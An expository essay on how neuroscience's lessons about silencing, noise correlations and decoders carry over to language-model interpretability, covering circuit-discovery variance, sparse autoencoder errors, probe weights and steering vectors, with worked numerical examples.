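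Mice show a similar mismatch on a larger scale. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2021) found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex as mice turned a wheel to report what they saw. Silencing parts of the cortex biased the mice's choices only when it targeted visual cortex or one frontal area.

LIP may still contribute. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and analysed the first trials separately. All four of their monkeys initially chose the target on the affected side less often. In most sessions the bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. In the three monkeys that received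 muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

Something else had evidently taken over, so an average over a whole session or many sessions could miss the effect, although Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation and found none. The larger experiment makes it likely that LIP influences choices in an intact brain, but not that LIP adds up the evidence about motion, because the main effect was a preference for one side and the effect on sensitivity was inconsistent.

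### Why silencing can mislead

Silencing an area can also exaggerate its importance, because other areas may depend on its activity without using any information in it. Suppose a downstream neuron fires when its total input exceeds 12 units. Area A always supplies 10, and area B supplies between 0 and 5, depending on the stimulus, so the neuron fires whenever B supplies more than 2. Silencing A stops the neuron from firing, and the animal fails the task, even though A carried no information about the stimulus. If the neuron's threshold then drifted down to 2 over several days, the animal would recover with A still silenced.

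Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a 2015 study of zebra finches by Timothy Otchy and colleagues. Suddenly silencing a song area disrupted the birds' singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the area soon recovered. If the birds had needed the area to sing, permanent damage should have been at least as harmful as brief silencing. The sudden silencing had evidently disrupted the circuits that received the area's output.

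This weakens the case for MT a little. Moving the dots elsewhere in the visual field restored the monkeys' performance, which rules out a general disturbance but not one confined to downstream neurons that serve the original location. The stimulation experiment supports the case for MT because it shifted judgements in the direction that MT neurons signal.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose two areas estimate the same stimulus, with a shared error of variance 1 and a private error of variance 0.1 each. Averaging the two estimates gives a variance of 1 + 0.1/2 = 1.05, and losing either area raises the variance to 1.1. The animal's sensitivity falls by 2.3%, which is less than the 3.7% that Katz and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Both areas contribute equally, but an experimenter who silenced them one at a time might conclude that neither matters.

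Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) trained mice to remember during a short delay whether to lick left or right. Activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) of both hemispheres predicted the lick. When the researchers briefly silenced the ALM in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced it in both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the delay. Li and colleagues interpret this as two partly redundant modules, each able to maintain the plan and restore the other. Someone who silenced only one side could have mistakenly concluded that the activity wasn't needed to remember the plan.

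An area can even have a large influence on the decision and leave performance unchanged when it is gone. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predict a monkey's judgements of its own direction of travel better than neurons in another area, MSTd, but silencing MSTd impairs these judgements and silencing VIP doesn't. To see how this could happen, suppose the two areas make independent estimates with variances of 1 in MSTd and 3 in VIP. The ideal decoder would give VIP a quarter of the weight, but suppose the brain gives it half:

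| Areas used | Variance of the monkey's estimate |
|---|---|
| Both, with equal weight | 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1 |
| MSTd only | 1 |
| VIP only | 3 |

Silencing VIP removes some information but also removes the noise that VIP was adding, and here the two effects cancel. VIP's estimate also has the higher choice correlation, 0.87 compared with 0.5 for MSTd. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that either too much or too little weight on VIP could explain the real data, depending on how the areas share noise. They propose measuring choice correlations while one area is silenced to find out which is correct. Some of VIP's choice signal may not be sensory. Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, found that choice-related signals dominated the tuning of VIP neurons and could not be predicted from their responses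 to the stimulus.

### Patterns the circuit never produces

Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz argued in 2017 that perturbations are hard to interpret when they push activity into patterns that don't occur naturally. Suppose two neurons always fire equally, and a downstream neuron's response is

(r₁ + r₂) + 5(r₁ − r₂)

In natural activity the second term is always zero, so it doesn't affect behaviour. If an experimenter adds 10 spikes to neuron 1 alone, the response rises by 10 + 50 = 60. Most of that rise comes from a connection pattern that has no effect during natural activity, so the experimenter would greatly overestimate neuron 1's role. Adding 5 spikes to each neuron would raise the response by 10, just as it would if the animal's own activity rose by the same amount.

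Exciting a group of MT neurons with the same preferred direction is closer to producing a natural pattern of activity, since real motion excites them together. But an electric current also makes neurons fire in unusual synchrony and can activate fibres passing through the area. Silencing a whole area rarely resembles anything natural. To stay within natural patterns, an experimenter would have to know which patterns are natural and control many neurons separately.

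Changing neural activity along the direction that best predicts a choice may be a poor way to change the choice. In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) fitted artificial networks to recordings of 7,884 neurons from the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) of mice performing a delayed licking task. Three dimensions of the activity coded for the sound cue, the choice and the lick. The networks needed about seven more, called residual dimensions, to reproduce the recordings well. Activity along the residual dimensions barely differed between left and right trials.

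The researchers then perturbed the fitted networks. Pushing activity along the choice dimension had little effect until late in the delay, because the activity returned to its previous course. Pushing it along certain residual dimensions often reversed the choice, even though each accounted for only 1 to 4% of the variance.

A simple system with one choice dimension and one residual dimension behaves similarly. At each step, activity along each dimension halves, and the choice dimension also receives twice the previous residual activity. The table shows how a push of 1 unit along each dimension affects the choice dimension.

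| Step | Choice activity after a push along the choice dimension | Choice activity after a push along the residual dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.5 |

If the decision reverses when the choice activity moves by 1.5 units, only the push along the residual dimension reverses it. A decoder trained to predict the choice would ignore that dimension if activity along it had the same average on left and right trials.

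Natural fluctuations could have the same effect. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted a network to single trials from 102 neurons recorded together. Changes confined to the coding dimensions did not reliably turn correct choices into errors, but equally large changes that included residual dimensions did. Some variability that an analyst would discard as irrelevant to the task might therefore cause the animal's mistakes.

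The researchers made all these perturbations in fitted networks, not in mice. They report that the results agree with an earlier experiment that used light to stimulate selected ALM neurons in live animals. But networks with different connections can reproduce the same recordings and respond differently to perturbation, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the residual dimensions have this influence in the brain. A direct test would stimulate the neurons that contribute most to those dimensions, within their normal range of firing, and check whether the mice change their choices.

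## What counts as a trial, and as noise, in a language model

Researchers can rerun a language model almost exactly and record all of its internal activity. One could draw three quite different conclusions from this about how much of the neuroscience still applies.

One view is that an artificial network is a neural population like any other, so most of the methods apply. The best argument for this view is that the mathematics doesn't depend on biology. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar (2025), in *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models*, ran a small language model as several parallel streams, each with its own slight adjustments, and combined their internal representations. The formula for averaging correlated MT neurons also applies to the streams' errors, so averaging helps less when the errors are correlated. They therefore trained the streams to differ, and scores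 on six tests of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) improved by 14.6% on average. Too many streams made the scores worse, and three of four tests of factual knowledge showed no benefit.

The match with neuroscience is looser than it looks from the formula. The similarity measure compares the streams' whole representations, so two streams that agree because both are right count as highly correlated. A neuroscientist would say this measure mixes signal correlation with noise correlation.

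The opposite conclusion is that language models have no noise problem, because they are repeatable and fully recorded. Much of the neuroscience was developed to deal with small samples of neurons, a few hundred trials and unmeasured eye movements, none of which affects a language model. If repeats of an input give identical activations, the noise covariance is zero, and any difference between the activations for two inputs is enough to tell them apart. There is then no dispute over whether shared noise limits information. A researcher can also patch one component, rerun the model and learn exactly how that change affects the output for that input.

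A more cautious view is that only the habit of deciding which inputs a claim covers, and checking how far the result depends on the ones tested, carries over. The best argument for this view is that exact measurements still differ between inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exactly how much each connection in GPT-2 small, an early language model, affected the output for each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. The runs involved no randomness, but a researcher who wants to know how the model performs a task, and not just how it handled one sentence, still has to generalise from a sample of inputs.

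The evidence best fits the cautious view, although some of the mathematics carries over. The law of total variance holds for any quantity that varies, so a researcher can divide the variance of a network's activations much as a neuroscientist would. It is harder to decide what should count as a repeat.

### Five candidates for a trial

| What the researcher repeats | What varies | Closest equivalent in neuroscience |
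|---|---|---|
| The same input | Rounding errors | Variability from an unrecorded cause |
| The same prompt, with random sampling | The choice of each new token | Noise added at the decision |
| A paraphrase | The wording | Trials with the same direction of motion but different dots |
| Another example of a concept | Everything except the concept | The spread of responses within a group of stimuli |
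| The training of the model | The random starting point | Differences between animals |

Reruns of the same input are the closest thing to an ordinary trial, and their outputs aren't always identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a large model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose its most probable token, which should have made every answer the same, but it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

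The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server that runs a language model changes the order of its additions depending on how many requests it is processing at once. When Thinking Machines used software that fixes the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests instead of 26.

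The variation that looks like noise to one user therefore comes from other users' traffic, which that user can't see. It resembles the ongoing cortical activity that Arieli and colleagues filmed in cats, except that a researcher can remove it completely. The variation is also tiny until it changes a token. After that, the model is processing a different text in each run, so activations at the 500th token of two answers are no longer responses to the same stimulus.

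Sampled continuations vary more because chatbots usually draw each token at random from the probabilities the model has computed. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, about 70 of 100 runs will begin with "yes". The draw happens after the model computes these probabilities, so the activations for the prompt are the same in every run. They therefore can't predict which token will be drawn, and each unit's choice probability is exactly 0.5. The researcher doesn't need repeated runs to estimate the 70%, because the model outputs it. The drawn token then becomes part of the model's input, so later activations differ between "yes" and "no" runs because of the choice. This is an extreme version of the feedback that complicates choice probabilities in the brain.

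Paraphrasing a prompt changes its wording but keeps its meaning. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to count the word "apple" in a list of ten apples. Five phrasings of the request produced the answers 14, 10, 8, 10 and 8. Ten runs of the original phrasing with different random seeds all produced 14, as expected, because the model always chose its most probable token.

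The model gets three of the five phrasings wrong, and asking again wouldn't help. But if we treated the phrasings as trials, the model would look like an unbiased but noisy counter, because its answers have a mean of exactly 10 and a variance of 6. Small details of format matter too, since separating the apples with commas instead of spaces was enough to produce the correct answer. Venkatesh used a single prompt for each condition, so these results don't show how common such failures are.

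The nearest equivalent in neuroscience to paraphrasing a prompt is an experiment that shows new random dots on each trial. In both cases, a deterministic system can look noisy if the researcher ignores details of the input that change between trials. But a known random process generates the dots, so an average over them has a clear meaning, while an average over paraphrases depends on which ones the researcher happened to think of.

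Different examples of one concept have even less in common. Across several hundred sentences about baseball bats, the activation at "bat" varies with the player, the tense and the sentence's other content. A researcher could use the covariance of these activations to calculate linear Fisher information, which would describe how well a linear probe separates these sentences from another set. But much of the variation this calculation counts as noise would be information about the rest of the sentence, which the model may need. The result would also change with the choice of sentences, just as grouping gratings with slightly different orientations can add apparent noise to recordings from V1.

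Retraining a model from a new random starting point is more like studying another animal than running another trial. Unit 7 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 7 in the next, so researchers have to compare the overall geometry of the activations. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) did this in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* for 1,800 networks that compress images, including 50 random starting points for each design. They could often identify a network's starting point from its geometry. In a second set of networks, which classified images, those with the same settings but different starting points tended to be similar. The effect of the starting point therefore seems to depend on the kind of network. Retraining also lets researchers change the starting point and nothing else, which they can't do in animal research.

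### Networks with real noise

Some artificial networks do respond differently to the same input, so researchers can compare their variability directly with the brain's. The 1,800 networks that Duong and colleagues analysed were variational autoencoders. For each image, such a network computes a mean and a covariance, then draws its internal representation at random from the distribution they define. A researcher can therefore read the noise covariance directly instead of estimating it from trials.

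To compare two networks, Duong and colleagues used a distance that includes both the average response and the noise. For a single unit with bell-shaped noise,

squared distance = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the mean response and σ is the standard deviation. If two units have means of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 3 and 4, the squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5, and most of it comes from the means. With many units, the second part compares the size, shape and orientation of the noise clouds, after rotating one network's axes to match the other's as closely as possible.

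Duong and colleagues applied the same measure to V1 recordings from 31 mice. The mice's brains differed from one another more in noise than in average response when the mice viewed gratings, and more in average response when they viewed natural scenes. The image-compressing networks showed a similar reversal, with untrained networks differing mostly in noise and trained ones mostly in average response. The similarity is only in which of the two distances is larger, and many unrelated causes could produce that. Duong and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

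The 339 image classifiers in the second set had no noise of their own, so the researchers added random noise to the images, which then spread through each network. This resembles how noise in the retina reaches every neuron in V1. Arranging the networks by noise geometry gave a clearly different map from arranging them by average response, so the noise contained information about the networks that the averages did not.

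These results support treating networks as neural populations when they have noise to measure. An ordinary language model has no noise inside its forward pass except rounding error. A researcher could add some, but would then have to choose where it enters and how it is distributed, which are the things a neuroscientist is trying to discover.

### How much circuits change with the data

Researchers who look for circuits usually average over many examples of a task. In a standard test of subject-verb agreement, one input might begin "The book on the table" and its partner "The books on the table". The researcher replaces the activation on one connection between components (an edge) with the activation from the partner input, and measures how far the model's preference shifts between singular and plural verbs. Averaging this shift over many pairs gives each edge a score, and the edges with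 the largest scores make up the circuit.

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 edges each share 80, they contain 120 distinct edges in total, so their index is 80/120 = 0.67. If they share 60, it is 60/140 = 0.43.

Méloux and colleagues repeatedly searched for circuits in three small models while changing the data. The average index was 0.56 when they resampled a dataset with replacement (a bootstrap), 0.79 when they used new datasets, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest requiring an index above 0.8 under the bootstrap before calling a circuit stable.

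The low bootstrap figure is hard to interpret. A bootstrap is meant to imitate collecting a new dataset, so the first two figures should be similar, and the gap suggests that the conditions differed in some other way. The bootstrap circuits also described the model poorly. On average, they gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs, compared with 15% for paraphrased prompts. Disagreement between such inaccurate circuits may reflect the search method more than the model.

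*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much the circuit changes with a new batch of examples from the same source, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the examples are reworded. Sample-wise variance is how much a single circuit's performance differs between inputs.

Some resampling variance comes from approximating the scores. Measuring every edge exactly takes very many runs, so researchers estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Méloux and colleagues found that with one common approximation, the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was often larger than its mean. Relative to the mean, this spread was roughly double that of the exact scores.

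A more accurate shortcut moves the input from one sentence to its partner in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies it by the total change in activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the change in that step, then add up the results. Suppose an activation changes by 9 in the first of two steps and by 1 in the second, and the gradients are 0.1 and 2. The older method gives 10 × 1.05 = 10.5, while the newer one gives 0.1 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 2.9. The newer result is closer to the true effect because most of the change happened in the first step, when the output was insensitive to the activation.

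Researchers tested the method by drawing four sets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. The circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the older method, and often more. A better method reduces this part of the variance, just as a better electrode reduces measurement noise.

Sample-wise variance in a circuit's faithfulness can be large without being a real problem. Researchers often measure faithfulness as the shift in preference the circuit produces divided by the shift the full model produces. If the model's preference shifts by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.4, the faithfulness is 0.8. If the model's shifts by only 0.01 and the circuit's by −0.09, the gap is still 0.1, but the faithfulness is −9. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from examples on which the model's shift was close to zero, and concluded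 that this kind of variance is mostly harmless.

Some of it may matter, however. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report on a project at AI Safety Camp (a research programme), describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement with an average faithfulness of 0.83. The researchers then removed the prompts on which the model's answer was uncertain, to avoid dividing by very small numbers. The average fell to 0.53, and the scores formed two clusters because the circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest. The average therefore described neither group. One possible explanation is that the model uses different components for different kinds of prompt.

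### Why averaging over templates misleads

Wu and colleagues found that models use different components when the wording changes. They took 1,000 examples of one task, written in several templates (sentence patterns with slots for different words), and identified a circuit for each example separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in another small model, Pythia-160M, and in two other tasks.

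An invented example with four edges shows what averaging does to such a model:

| Edge | Effect in template A | Effect in template B | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A researcher who kept only the top edge would choose edge 3, which isn't the most important edge in either template. In each template, no edge has a larger effect than edge 4, but its effects cancel out in the average.

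Neuroscientists make the same error when they average over a hidden state, such as whether the animal is running, and count the switching between states as noise. Templates can create apparent noise too. Suppose an edge always has an effect of 0.75 in template A and 0.25 in template B. Across an equal mix of the two, the effect has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard deviation is half the mean, about the ratio that Méloux and colleagues often found across inputs, but here all the variation comes from the template. A researcher could estimate how much of the real variance comes from templates by comparing the variance within templates with the variance between their averages.

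The strong dependence on templates seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues measured for paraphrased prompts. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual examples. If two datasets contain similar mixtures of templates, their average circuits will be similar even when each template uses a different circuit. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single mechanism for the task.

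A template is easier to control for than an animal's hidden state, because the researcher can see the wording. But there is no general way to predict which templates share a circuit, and the possible templates are unlimited. Wu and colleagues conclude that a task's complete circuit may be impossible to find, and that changing a known circuit may have unpredictable effects on new wordings. In one example, they patched in a circuit from another sentence to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

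As a possible remedy, they also trained models with very few nonzero weights, hoping these would reuse one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the weights became sparser. But in one of the two tasks, overlap between circuits for different tasks rose at least as much, so the models may just have had fewer components to choose from. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of examples that use the same circuit. This is like sorting trials by the animal's state before averaging them. It would make the average meaningful, though a person might not recognise the resulting "tasks".

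### The part a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs each activation with some error. The same activation always produces the same error, so the error isn't noise in the neuroscientist's sense. It is more useful to ask whether the error contains anything the model uses.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an experiment from earlier that year in which Gurnee replaced activations with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions. This harmed the model's ability to predict text more than moving the activations the same distance in random directions. Later studies found that the gap disappeared when researchers instead moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations. Reconstruction error is therefore about as harmful as the ordinary differences between activations, and more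 harmful than random noise, most of which presumably falls in directions that matter little to the model.

Engels and colleagues then tested how well the error can be predicted from the original activation. Using about 247,000 activations from each model they studied, they fitted linear rules and tested them on activations left out of the fitting. The rules explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the size of the error, and 15 to 72% of the variance in the error itself, depending on the autoencoder. Large and small autoencoders also tended to make their biggest errors on the same tokens.

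If an autoencoder lacks a feature, such as one for legal language, its error will always include the part of the activation that the feature would represent, and a linear rule can predict that part. A larger autoencoder might learn the feature and remove that error. The nonlinear part of the error seems to be different. In the middle layers of two models, its size stayed about the same as autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. A new autoencoder trained on this part rebuilt it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. The nonlinear part still made the model's predictions worse in proportion to its size.

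The AI Safety Camp researchers studied the errors' role in a circuit. They confirmed an earlier finding that removing the errors in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, damaged the circuit far more than removing the errors in the individual layers' outputs. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, they suggest the errors may contain intermediate steps of a calculation that later layers complete. They call this idea speculative, and not all of them fully agreed with it.

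There is also a mathematical reason to expect useful information in the error. An autoencoder limited to a few features at a time represents a single strong cue well, but variation spread over many dimensions poorly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves, for a simplified case, that if variation is spread evenly over k dimensions and the autoencoder keeps its K largest features, it captures at most a fraction of about (K log k)/k. With 50 features and 4,000 dimensions, that is roughly 10%. If a model encoded something important in this way, nearly all of it would end up in the error, and a researcher who inspected only the features would miss it.

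The share of variance that an autoencoder reconstructs is an unreliable measure of what it preserves. Suppose an activation has a variance of 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and only the second direction affects the model's answer. An autoencoder that loses the second direction entirely still reconstructs 90% of the variance, but it removes everything in the activation that affects the answer. Losing the same amount of variance from the first direction would give the same 90% and leave the answer intact. To address this, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes penalising the autoencoder during training when linear decoders give different results on the reconstruction and the original.

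In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch between variance and importance in practice. A linear rule can predict much of a layer's activation from an earlier layer, so they trained autoencoders only on what the rule missed and used the rule to fill in the predictable part. In Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, these autoencoders rebuilt 78 to 86% of the variance, compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary ones.

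The researchers then replaced the activations at four layers with the autoencoders' reconstructions. When every autoencoder received activations from an unmodified run, the new kind preserved the model's predictions better at every setting. When errors from earlier layers carried into later ones, ordinary autoencoders did better with very few active features, and the new kind did better with 160 or 320. The ordinary autoencoders reconstructed more of the variance in every comparison, so choosing by that measure alone would have missed the cases where the new kind preserved predictions better.

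## What carries over from decoding and perturbation to probes and interventions

A language model's activations barely change when it is rerun on the same sentence. But for a probe trained to read one variable, most differences between sentences act as noise, so the mathematics of correlated neurons applies to probes, with sentences in place of trials.

### A large weight on a unit with no signal

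Suppose a researcher trains a probe on two units to separate sentences about baseball bats from sentences about the animal. Unit 1's average activation is 1 higher for baseball sentences and unit 2's is the same for both, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both units have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both also respond to sentence length.

The simplest probe uses the mean difference as its weights, which here means reading unit 1 and ignoring unit 2. Its squared discriminability (the square of the change in its mean output, divided by the output's variance) is 1²/1 = 1. The best linear probe multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives weights proportional to (1, −0.9). Its mean output still changes by 1, but the variance of its output is

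1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

so its squared discriminability is 1/0.19 = 5.26. If the activations have bell-shaped distributions and the two groups are equally common, accuracy rises from 69% to 87%.

Unit 2's activation alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of bat, yet its weight is nearly as large as unit 1's. The probe uses unit 2 to cancel the effect of sentence length on unit 1, just as a decoder can use an unresponsive neuron to cancel shared noise. Someone who used the weights to locate where the model represents the meaning of "bat" would wrongly include unit 2, and would probably conclude that baseball lowers unit 2's activity.

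Neuroscientists had been making this mistake with brain recordings, taking a large decoder weight as evidence that a channel carries the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example in which one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so the two weights are equally large. In another example, the channel without the signal gets twice the weight of the channel with it. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

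Haufe and colleagues address this by converting the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel varies with the decoder's output. For a single variable, the pattern is proportional to the covariance matrix multiplied by the weights. In the two-unit example, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 for unit 1 and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for unit 2, the same direction as the mean difference. This calculation uses the covariance within each group, while Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data, which gives the same direction. The weights and the pattern agree only in special cases, such as when the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable.

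A probe's weights show how to read a variable, and the pattern shows where it appears, but neither shows whether the model uses it. The pattern also depends on the examples. If the baseball sentences in the dataset happened to be longer than the others, units that respond to length would appear in both the pattern and the mean difference.

In language models, the weights and the pattern can differ much more than in this example. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models write out their reasoning on 25 kinds of task. They copied activations from that reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and noted which ones produced the correct answer. Then they trained 150 linear probes to predict which activations would do so.

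Mehrafarin and Konstas compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.74 in the two-unit example. The pattern and the mean difference were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. When they trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar sets of weights typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

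### How the penalty changes the probe

Probe weights also depend on how the researcher trains the probe. In the two-unit example, most of the best probe's squared discriminability comes from the direction in which unit 1 rises and unit 2 falls. That direction has a variance of only 0.1 and contributes 0.5/0.1 = 5, while the direction in which both units rise together has a variance of 1.9 and contributes 0.5/1.9 = 0.26.

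Researchers usually penalise large weights to keep a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training data. But a probe needs large weights to use a direction in which activations barely vary. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that the usual penalty on each direction is inversely proportional to the variance along it, so it pushes probes towards high-variance directions. If the penalty has the same effect as adding 1 to each unit's variance, the weights in our example become (1, −0.45) and the squared discriminability falls from 5.26 to 2.55. With a very large penalty, the weights approach the mean difference.

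Holstege and colleagues see this preference as a problem because misleading cues often lie along high-variance directions. In one simulation, a high-variance misleading feature matched the correct label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Ordinary probes relied on it and did badly. Whitening the data first, which rescales every direction to the same variance and removes correlations, gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples. When there are about as many noise dimensions as training examples, whitening can greatly inflate directions whose variance the researcher has underestimated, as can happen in neural recordings with too few trials.

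### Directions for reading and directions for steering

A fair comparison of steering vectors scales each one to change the probe's output by the average difference between the two groups. In the two-unit example, the mean difference adds (1, 0), while the vector along the probe's weights adds about (0.55, −0.50). If later layers respond only to unit 1, the second vector has about 55% of the intended effect, and it also disturbs whatever the model uses unit 2 for. If later layers subtract unit 2 from unit 1 as the probe does, the two vectors work equally well. We can therefore use the covariance to choose the better direction for reading, but to choose the better one for steering we need to know how later layers use the two units.

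Experiments mostly favour the mean difference for steering. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used true and false statements about cities to find directions in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, then added them to the model's activations while it judged statements about the meanings of Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones, the probe's weights scored 0.13 and the mean difference scored 0.77, although both classified such statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions scored 0.55 and 0.58, and the probe's weights were slightly better at making true statements seem false. The mean difference's advantage may depend on the model.

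In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, with 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They measured detection by the chance that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it, which is the calculation neuroscientists use for choice probability. To measure steering, they had another language model rate the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

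| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the poor steering scores of sparse autoencoders, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. The researchers trained the most successful direction both to detect the concept and to change the output, but asking the model for the concept worked better still.

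Steering with the mean difference can also fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to steer a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The attempts included steering with probe weights, with the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and with adapters trained for the purpose. These changed the output, but none consistently raised success on new questions. One adapter earned more reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks, though tests this small could miss a modest effect.

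Successful steering doesn't establish what a direction represents. *The Geometry of Truth* also tested a direction found without truth labels, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text. It scored 0.70 in the smaller Llama 2, almost as high as the direction found with labels. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so this test could not separate an effect on truth from an effect on likelihood.

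Mehrafarin and Konstas had more success with a separate direction for each question. They took the mean of the activations that had produced the correct answer and subtracted half the mean of those that hadn't. Turning one activation to point in that direction raised the accuracy of Llama's immediate answers from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. But they used the correct answers to sort the activations, so each direction may partly contain the answer to its question. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

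### Information that the model may not use

In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues tested whether models represent information their task doesn't require. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which properties such as verb tense didn't help with the task. Probes could still decode those properties from the activations. As with orientation in mouse V1, being able to decode a property did not show that it affected the answer.

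The same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses a property by removing information about it. They trained a linear probe to read the property, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could read the property. Then they measured how much worse the model predicted words than it did after they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened the predictions.

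Deleting one direction may not remove the whole signal, as the two-unit example shows. If the researcher deletes the best probe's direction, (1, −0.9), the remaining direction still has a squared discriminability of 0.24, and a new probe would be right about 60% of the time. Deleting the mean difference removes the signal in one step, because the two groups then have the same average. But in this example it also deletes everything else in unit 1, including its information about sentence length. If the model then gets worse, losing that other information could be the reason.

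Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated real from invented perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things, and adding the mean difference between the two groups' activations made it fabricate more often.

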